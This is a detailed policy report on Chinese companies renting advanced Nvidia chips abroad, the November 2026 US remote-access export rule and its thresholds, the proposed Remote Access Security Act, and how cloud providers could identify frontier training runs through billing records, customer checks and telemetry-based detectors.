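ChinaTalk argues that without a credible number, judgements about whether the chip controls work are based on hunches. It also argues that the US government should be able to examine cloud providers' operations, even if it doesn't intend to restrict them.

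### What lawful rentals looked like

Chinese developers had more reason to rent after April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. TechSpot reports that they moved steadily to leased clusters outside China from then on. A data centre executive in Singapore called leasing "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally. Renting also had no quantity limit. According to King, licences to buy Nvidia's H200 reportedly stop at 75,000 chips per customer, and Chinese customers could rent but not buy the more advanced Blackwell chips.

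The largest deal with detailed figures involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware, following The Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for 500 server racks in Malaysia with 72 Blackwell chips in each, or 36,000 in all. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would own and operate them. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, would supply the hardware for about $2.5 billion. ByteDance would use it for research outside China and to serve customers around the world, according to *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, a Reuters story carried by Newswav. Reuters could not immediately verify the plan.

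Each of these B200 chips is a little over twice as fast as an H100 by Nvidia's specifications, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s. That is about an eighth of King's lower estimate, and more than enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal as long as the cluster complied with US export controls.

An Aolani spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that the company was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so the deal would expand it about 25-fold. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who was paying. The deal was lawful under the rules of the time because Aolani, not ByteDance, would own the chips. An owner is not very independent if a Chinese customer supplies the money, reserves the whole cluster and is the only reason for building it, but the law still depended on who owned the chips.

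Tencent made a similar arrangement in Japan, a close US ally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. That is equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, roughly the number needed for a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Carnegie also describes Chinese customers reserving capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time, and stresses that these rentals were neither secret nor illegal.

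Smaller companies could do the same. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta. Aivres supplied these racks too. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. INF Tech never owned or imported the chips, so, as with ByteDance, there was no shipment to a Chinese company.

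Customers don't need a fast connection to use rented chips. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. A rule that covered only access over the internet would miss customers who travel to the data centre.

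### Where renting ends and smuggling begins

Rented and smuggled chips were very different in law before November 2026, though press accounts often put them under one heading, such as "China's access to banned chips". The table lists the main arrangements for a chip that needed a licence to enter China.

| Arrangement | Where the chip is | Position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents from a US provider | United States | Generally lawful |
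| A Chinese company rents from an independent Malaysian provider | Malaysia | Generally lawful |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys the chip | Malaysia | Licence needed |
| A front company buys the chip for a hidden Chinese owner | Malaysia | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company sends the chip on to China | China | Licence needed; smuggling if done without one |

The arrangements in the second and fourth rows can look identical to a visitor, because in both, a company with a foreign address runs a hall full of servers for a Chinese customer. An inspector would have to trace the provider's ownership and finances to tell them apart.

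Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how difficult that can be. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, importing $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. Thairath Online, drawing on Bloomberg, puts the imports at about 136,000 chips and says that Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba. Megaspeed's main data centres were in Malaysia.

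Renting those chips to Alibaba was not in itself an offence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* noted that serving Chinese customers remotely isn't necessarily illegal, but can be if the provider is acting on a Chinese firm's behalf. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its own inspections had found no sign of chips going missing. But C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

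The US Commerce Department had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025, but that inquiry concerned possible false declarations about server purchases. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), the country's Ministry of Home Affairs explains that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. American officials therefore couldn't rely on Singapore's police to check what became of the chips. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

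The criminal case is about smuggling. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men for conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). One of the men co-founded the US server maker Super Micro. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to such allegations (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

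Prosecutors say that a Chinese businessman used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and that the group showed inspectors fake "dummy" servers after the real ones had gone to China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, and that the Super Micro co-founder then allegedly arranged for a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers instead. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the other two men are at large. Megaspeed is not a defendant and says its business is lawful.

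If the allegations are true, the same company lawfully rented out chips in Malaysia while smuggling helped it serve customers in China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that, besides its reported rentals, Alibaba was named by people familiar with a US investigation as one of several end customers for servers that a Thai company may have helped to smuggle, though this remains a suspicion.

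The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are easy to confuse because they are almost the same. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, while King's figure for rented chips is 670,000. Court cases and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of Epoch AI's 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Far less smuggling appears in trade records. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which would buy about 400 chips at Megaspeed's average price.

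Adding the two central estimates gives about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than China's lawful purchases and domestic production combined, according to Epoch AI's figures. But the sum could include some chips twice. If a company reports that it is renting out a cluster in Malaysia when the servers are actually in China, the chips may appear as rented in one estimate and as smuggled in the other.

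## What does US law now require when a Chinese company rents chips?

Renting advanced AI chips to a Chinese company now often requires a US licence, depending on where the chips are and how many the company uses. BIS's rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, covers data centres abroad that supply Chinese customers with more computing power than about 760 H100s. It doesn't seem to cover data centres in the United States, whatever the size of the rental.

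The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments and can still change the text. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, with writing the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide on licences, and some of the most important wording is unclear.

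### Who needs a licence

The official document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds a new end-use control to the export regulations, at 15 C.F.R. 744.24. It applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" where older rules had "artificial intelligence", because of a recent executive order. The chips are the same.)

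Morrison Foerster explains that the knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction. A server maker clearly has knowledge if it fills an order for 36,000 chips knowing that the buyer plans to rent them all to ByteDance, but a company that sells the same chips to a large cloud provider with thousands of customers may not. BIS tries to close this gap by requiring chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

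A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts, but a French company with Chinese engineers does not. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore and has no parent company in China would seem not to count, even if its staff and investors stay the same.

The control covers "direct or indirect" access and computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so a Chinese company can't avoid it just by renting through a reseller in Dubai. It probably also covers a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, since the computing is for that company even if the contractor holds the account.

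BIS will review licence applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so the rule's strictness depends partly on how many licences BIS grants.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user, because BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. Under the rest of the rule, a provider mainly needs to know who its customer is, but to use this exemption it also needs to know what the customer is doing. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips to recommend TikTok videos and later use some of them to train a language model, and a provider that rents out bare machines might not notice the change.

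US export rules often disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign-made product. According to Morrison Foerster, that allowance doesn't apply here, so a company can't avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign server.

BIS also added a separate licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. The requirement applies regardless of who will rent the chips. An independent Malaysian provider that could previously buy chips freely must now get a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they file regular reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption covers only this requirement, so an American provider with a data centre in Malaysia can bring in chips without a licence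 but still can't use them to supply Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount.

### Chips that are already installed

BIS relies on the "in-country transfer" to control rentals of chips already in use. The export regulations define such a transfer as a change in an item's use or user within the same foreign country.

Suppose a company in Thailand buys 5,000 H100s and rents them to local banks. Two years later the banks leave, and a Chinese AI developer wants to rent 2,000 of the chips. Under the new rule, the owner needs a licence before it can rent them to the developer, even though the chips don't move. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export, for example because it bought the chips second-hand.

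Existing rentals are harder to fit into this scheme. A data centre that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. But if it continues serving the same customer on the same chips, nobody has shipped anything and the use hasn't changed, so it isn't obvious which export or transfer the licence would authorise.

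A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This threat to cut off later purchases will work best on companies that want to keep buying American chips. A provider that plans to run its current chips until they wear out has much less to lose. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so a provider might challenge them in court.

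BIS can also put pressure on foreign governments. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and says the consequences could include import restrictions and new licence requirements. This could matter in places like Singapore, where local authorities have no duty to enforce US export law.

### Does the limit apply to each customer or to all of them together?

The control applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with computing that exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). Only the computing available to those companies counts, so a site with 100,000 chips is below the limit if it rents 500 H100s to a company in Beijing and the rest to non-Chinese customers.

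The law is less clear about a site with several Chinese customers. If 20 unrelated start-ups each rent 40 H100s, each is far below the limit, but their combined 800 chips exceed it. If the limit applied to each customer separately, the site could rent 700 H100s to each of the 20, or 14,000 in all, without a licence.

BIS's explanation supports both readings. One sentence refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" with Chinese headquarters, while others refer to "companies". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster uses the plural and advises providers to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which makes more sense if those customers are counted together. The word "aggregate" before TPP doesn't show which reading is right,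 because BIS also uses it for the combined speed of the chips in a single shipment.

It remains unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a provider's Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing as key subjects for comments. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious provider will count all its Chinese customers together, since wrongly assuming separate limits could break the law. Providers may therefore follow the stricter reading even if BIS didn't intend it.

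The better reading also depends on the rule's purpose. A separate limit for each customer would be enough to stop any one company from using the site for a very large training run. A combined limit would restrict the total computing China gets from the site, including the chips that many smaller companies use to run models.

A provider also can't avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. The rule adds up computing across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single unit. The links can be purely digital, so the sites may be far apart. But suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five providers whose data centres aren't linked. It would apparently stay below the limit at every site while using 3,500 chips in total.

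### Are chips in the United States covered?

BIS describes the control as applying to data centres "wherever located", which could include those in Virginia or Texas. Other parts of the rule suggest that it covers only data centres abroad. The summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the background section to computing power in "foreign data centers". According to the press release, the purpose is to prevent circumvention through third countries.

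The legal structure also suggests that the control covers only foreign data centres. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. A chip shipped to a data centre in Virginia and kept there hasn't been exported, and the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer covers changes of use only within a foreign country. "Wherever located" therefore most likely means that the control applies in every foreign country, including close allies such as Japan.

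If this is right, a company in Shanghai can rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anybody needing a licence for the chips, as long as the work doesn't break the separate restrictions on weapons and military intelligence. The same rental in Japan would need a licence. One uncertain case is a provider that links an American data centre to a foreign one. BIS might count the American chips towards the total for the linked sites, and the provider could then need a licence for new chips at the foreign site because of the chips it rents out in the United States.

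The table shows how the rule applies when a provider rents newly bought chips to a Chinese company and has no other Chinese customers.

| Rental | Licence needed because of the customer | Licence needed to bring the chips into the country |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, from a Malaysian provider | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, from an American provider | Yes | No, on condition of reports |
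| 5,000 H100s in Japan, from a Japanese provider | Yes | No |
| 5,000 H100s in Japan, for video recommendations only | No | No |
| 500 H100s in Japan, from a Japanese provider | No | No |
| 5,000 H100s in Virginia, from an American provider | Apparently not | No |

BIS thus applies no size limit in the United States, where the government could most easily inspect the data centre or order the provider to cut off a customer. Chinese companies might respond by moving some of their rentals there, but the government could later close this route too.

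### What the threshold allows

The limit equals 758 H100s, or about 335 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would fill fewer than five of the 72-chip racks in ByteDance's Malaysian plan. That plan was about 100 times the limit, Tencent's rental in Japan about 45 times, and INF Tech's in Jakarta about seven times.

The limit doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend seems to exceed it, despite using only 48,000 chip-hours. A customer that rents 700 for five years stays below the limit and uses more than 30 million chip-hours.

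The table shows how long 758 H100s would take to do different jobs, with the two frontier runs again at 40 per cent of full speed. The times are calculated as if the work could be spread evenly over all the chips. That is unrealistic for the smallest jobs, but those would fit on a few servers anyway.

| Job | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 53 years |
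| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.5 years |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million chip-hours (H800) | 5 months |
| Pre-training in *EngGPT2* | 235,000 chip-hours (A100) | 4 days |
| Fine-tuning in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 17,200 chip-hours (H200) | 23 hours |
| One Firefox attack by GLM 5.3 | 500 chip-hours at most | 40 minutes |

DeepSeek-V3 shows where the limit falls between large and small jobs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released it in December 2024 and reported that training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, not counting earlier research and experiments. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same speed as the H100 for this kind of arithmetic. A customer just below the new limit could repeat the final training in five months.

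Better training methods would now shorten that time. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls 10-fold a year, matching V3 two years later takes a hundredth of the computing, or about a day and a half on 758 chips. If it falls 3-fold a year, matching V3 takes 17 days on the same chips.

A current frontier run is different. Since training runs longer than about nine months are rarely worthwhile, the most a developer could do on 758 H100s is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-fourteenth of a 10²⁶ run. The growth rates from the discussion of moving thresholds turn this ratio into a delay. With *g* for the yearly growth of frontier runs and *a* for the yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed ability:

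delay in years = log(frontier run ÷ rival's largest run) ÷ log(a × g)

With the latest central estimates (*a* × *g* = 50), a developer limited to 758 H100s would be about eight months behind a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With the older value of 13.5, it would be about a year behind. For a frontier run the size of Grok 4's, the delay would be about 13 months with the latest estimates and 20 months with the older value.

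| Frontier run | Delay if a × g is 50 | Delay if a × g is 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months | 12 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 13 months | 20 months |

These figures apply only to a developer with no other computing power, so they don't predict how far behind China will be. But they show that the number suits a policy of keeping a rival roughly a year behind. It is low enough to prevent a frontier training run at any one site, and high enough to let ordinary Chinese businesses rent a few hundred chips without a licence. It is unclear whether BIS chose the number with such a delay in mind.

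The same limit is almost useless for preventing customers from gaining a particular ability. In one year, a customer just below it could use about 6.6 million chip-hours, enough for more than 13,000 attempts at the Firefox attack or nearly 400 fine-tuning jobs of the size in the table. To require a licence for a single server with eight H100s, the limit would have to be about 95 times lower, which would affect a great many small companies.

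Lowering the limit still wouldn't make the rule a control on misuse, because the rule applies only to customers with headquarters or parents in embargoed countries. The limit wouldn't apply to a criminal group in Malaysia or a terrorist in Germany, however many chips they rented. BIS lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers it wants to prevent. The rule can reduce those dangers only when they come from the customers it covers, and mainly when they require a great deal of computing.

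### Earlier attempts to set limits

The Biden administration tried to control where chips went more than who would rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped the total for most countries outside a small group of allies. The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could have exceeded it.

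Small buyers could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. According to JD Supra, the buyer had to certify that it met the terms and tell BIS when it reached the yearly maximum. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s and roughly a quarter of the November 2026 threshold.

A country cap limits how much computing a Chinese company can rent in Malaysia by limiting how much Malaysia has. It doesn't require anyone to identify every chip's final user. But it also restricts Malaysian universities and banks, and a Chinese company could still have rented a large share of the permitted chips. The Carnegie Endowment describes the rule as only a limited step towards controlling cloud access.

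The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. The removal also ended a planned control on the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. The new rule relies on suppliers to find out whom the chips will serve, rather than limiting a country's total as the Diffusion Rule's caps did.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers of infrastructure services to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. Unlike the November 2026 rule, this proposal would have covered machines in the United States, and its identity checks would have applied to small customers too.

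The rule was still a proposal in December 2024, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported that the department might update it before the end of the year. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's section on AI training. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump signed in his first term.

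One KYC duty did take effect. Recipients of the chips that BIS allows into China must keep out unauthorised remote users, such as companies that BIS has restricted. Other conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require an independent laboratory to check every shipment and cap a product's sales to China and Macau at half its US sales. The KYC duty applies to any number of chips, so a restricted military company may not use even one of them. This makes the duty better suited than the November threshold to keeping out a particular user. But American officials have to rely on a company in China to apply it, and it does not stop dangerous users who are not on any list.

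### Why Congress is considering a law on access itself

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can require a licence only because someone shipped a chip abroad or changed its use there, not because of the rental itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing but does not completely overturn them.

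The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins. BIS could then require a licence when a Chinese company remotely uses a chip in Virginia, even though the chip never leaves the country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as a way to bring some foreign use of computing in the United States under export control.

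The difference also matters for enforcement. Under the November rule, a provider that is already serving Chinese customers and needs no more American chips has little to fear from the 90-day deadline. If BIS had authority over access, it could treat each new period of unlicensed service as a violation. It could also write rules for short rentals or particular kinds of work without tying the rules to a shipment or a change of use.

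Authority over access could also have a gap, since it might not cover customers who work inside the data centre, as Chinese engineers reportedly did in Malaysia. The November rule would still apply to them because it depends on whom the computing is for, so the two kinds of control could work together.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to restrict rentals but would not itself ban any. BIS would have to decide which customers, chips and services to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology expects this to require more KYC-style checks. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* advises companies to prepare for stricter customer verification and to prepare to keep records of individual transactions.

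The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Mondaq, Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are behind the Senate version. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. In May 2026, Carnegie Endowment reported that industry groups and foreign governments opposed the current bill because they were wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

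### Which cloud services should such a law cover?

"Cloud services" can mean almost anything that runs on someone else's computer. A developer that rents 5,000 bare machines uses advanced chips remotely, but so does a student in Paris who asks a chatbot for help with an essay. The term "foreign person" isn't limited to people from rival countries. If Congress defines access broadly, BIS could in principle regulate both, even if it doesn't want to.

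A law limited to infrastructure services would avoid regulating chatbots, but, as IAPS points out, a customer could move the same training job to a managed platform. If the goal is to keep a rival behind, there is no good reason to treat the two kinds of service differently.

Congress could instead define the service by what the customer can do with it. A law might cover any service that lets customers train or adjust a model above a certain size, whatever the provider calls it. That would include bare machines and managed training, but exclude most customers who only ask a finished model questions.

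But a finished model can also help a rival. A Chinese developer can distill a strong American model by training on its answers, without controlling the chips that produced them. A company may also want a lot of inference for its own products. If the law covered only training, BIS would need another power to deal with either case.

Misuse makes the choice harder still, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can rent a server and install an open-weight model, fine-tune a model on a managed platform, or ask a finished product directly. A law aimed at a fixed ability would need to cover all three levels, and small customers as well as large ones. That would take authority nearly as sweeping as the bill's opponents fear.

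BIS says the November 2026 rule targets computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and the control covers indirect access. A data centre in Malaysia that runs an open-weight model for a Chinese company's customers therefore seems to fall under the rule once the work exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, even if the Chinese company never logs into a machine. It is less clear how the limit applies to a finished product that thousands of customers share, because no customer has particular chips set aside. The provider would have to estimate what share of its computing goes to Chinese companies from moment to moment, and BIS would have to decide whether to count the average or the peak.

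## Can a cloud provider recognise a frontier training run?

A cloud provider would almost certainly notice a customer able to train a frontier model, because its billing records would show the customer renting tens of thousands of chips for months and paying well over $100 million. The provider would find it harder to establish what the customer is computing and who is behind the account. Developers that own their data centres don't appear in any provider's records.

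### How large the order has to be

The table gives the size of four training runs on H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed. Rent is calculated at $2 per chip-hour. The power figures are scaled down from Epoch AI's numbers for Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Chip-hours | Rent | Power |
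|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 350 million | $700 million | 250 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 70 million | $140 million | 50 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 7 million | $14 million | 5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 700,000 | $1.4 million | 0.5 megawatts |

Other estimates are of a similar size. The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's (Poleg, *The price of the frontier*). The largest power draw of any run is over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city uses (Poleg, *Frontier training power draw*). Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that 10²⁶ operations would take 60,000 H100s 90 days at 34 per cent of full speed. But they used too low a figure for the H100's full speed. At 34 per cent of the correct figure, the run would need about 38,000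 chips.

Egan and Heim point out that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that customers have to reserve scarce chips in advance. Chips have since become even scarcer. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a survey of companies that rent out AI chips, that "GPU supply has gone to zero". So before a large run begins, such as one on 32,000 chips, the provider has normally negotiated a contract that sets out the number of chips, the required speed of the links between them, the length of the rental and who will pay.

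Very few customers could sign such a contract. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, counts 12 organisations that have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the size considered here. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing power of five top frontier developers. Including newcomers and companies that could afford a run but haven't tried one, there are probably a few dozen candidates worldwide. They aren't all famous AI developers, as Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes one from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

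That list also shows how much more a provider knows than the public does. Epoch AI had to infer the computing used to train Claude 3 Opus from the model's test scores, while whoever supplied the chips could have looked up how many hours they were used.

However, a large order shows only that a customer could carry out a frontier run. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips at New Carlisle could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. A developer that already rents a site of that size can start a new run without ordering anything, so to detect it, the provider would have to monitor how the developer uses the chips.

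### What the provider sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several, large and small, to find out what information they hold.

| Information | Do providers have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
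| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, but the work slows down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, but the work slows down |
| Program code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Providers don't look at customers' code and data because their contracts forbid it, unless the law requires it or a fault makes it necessary. The number of chips and the hours of use are the most reliable information, since a customer that understated them would be asking for chips it couldn't use.

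To turn an invoice into a number of operations, a provider can reverse the formula that Epoch AI uses to convert the size of a training run into dollars:

FLOP = (bill ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × full speed of the chip × share of full speed achieved

Suppose a customer's bill for a 30-day month is $34.6 million, at $2 per chip-hour. Dividing gives 17.3 million chip-hours, which is 24,000 H100s running day and night. At full speed they would perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 40 per cent of full speed about 2.5 × 10²⁵. The provider may not know the true share, but it can't exceed 100 per cent. The customer will probably reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about four months and can't reach it in less than seven weeks. (If the customer trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, an H100 can work up to twice as fast, so a careful provider would halve those times.)

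A customer's bill covers all the computing it used, including experiments, failed attempts and serving users. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A customer's total can therefore exceed a computing threshold even if no single training run did.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim designed their 2023 scheme around this total. They suggested that the threshold start at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models, and that government and industry revise it regularly. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. It would have to finish its checks before the customer reached the threshold, or cut off access. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the customer with 24,000 chips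 would trigger the warnings after about 13 and 20 days and reach the threshold after 26.

For these checks, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It would also identify every "beneficial owner", meaning any person who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or has substantial control over it, and record their date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer planned to rent the chips to others.

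The government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. Egan and Heim's suggestions include:

- companies on the Entity List or a US sanctions list
- strong links to a country of concern, through owners, board members, managers, internet addresses or large flows of data
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more computing than the best current models need.

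Officials could then order the provider to pause or end the service. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the government might pay rewards to employees who reported violations.

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because most customers would use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. That was reasonable in 2023. But at the rates used here, a GPT-4-sized amount of computing now rents for about $30 million, and some companies spend that much just to run a popular product. A threshold left at its 2023 level would cover many businesses that don't train large models.

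The United States did not adopt the scheme. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. It thought providers probably knew something about their largest customers, but only informally. The November 2026 rule has since required data centres abroad to look into Chinese ownership.

### What happened when banks had to report

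Egan and Heim took much of their design from banking, where the early results were poor. The Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report large cash transactions, but regulators didn't enforce the requirement between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people divided their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. Congress later made structuring itself a crime.

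Cloud providers have at least as much reason as banks to avoid asking customers awkward questions. A single frontier run can bring in $140 million, and a fine of $500,000 would be less than half a per cent of that. Penalties would have to be much larger, or include losing access to new chips, to change a provider's behaviour.

Cloud screening should cost far less than the screening banks do. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Banks have to watch millions of customers moving fairly small sums. A cloud provider that screens only for frontier training might investigate a dozen customers a year, and could afford to visit each of them.

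### Can the provider tell training from other work?

A customer with 30,000 chips may be training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather. Heim and colleagues describe several signs of large-scale training: the chips are busy at a fairly constant rate, the servers exchange data in regular patterns, and little data travels to or from the internet. A popular chatbot, by contrast, sends answers to its users over the internet all day.

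Heim and colleagues report that software for recognising such patterns told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from a university computing centre. They doubt that the result would carry over to commercial clouds, where customers use more varied programs and hardware. They also think a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

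Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did better with less information in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings a second apart, including power draw, temperature and memory use, from ordinary Nvidia chips during 1,404 runs of AI and other programs. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It works partly because training uses more energy than inference on the same amount of text. Training also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which brings the total arithmetic to about three times that of inference.

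Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their software by disguising training as other work in 20 ways. When the training ran on several chips at once, the software caught at least 99.6 per cent of it, even if the disguise was new to it. It did worst against disguises designed with knowledge of how it works, recognising between 43 and 87 per cent of them.

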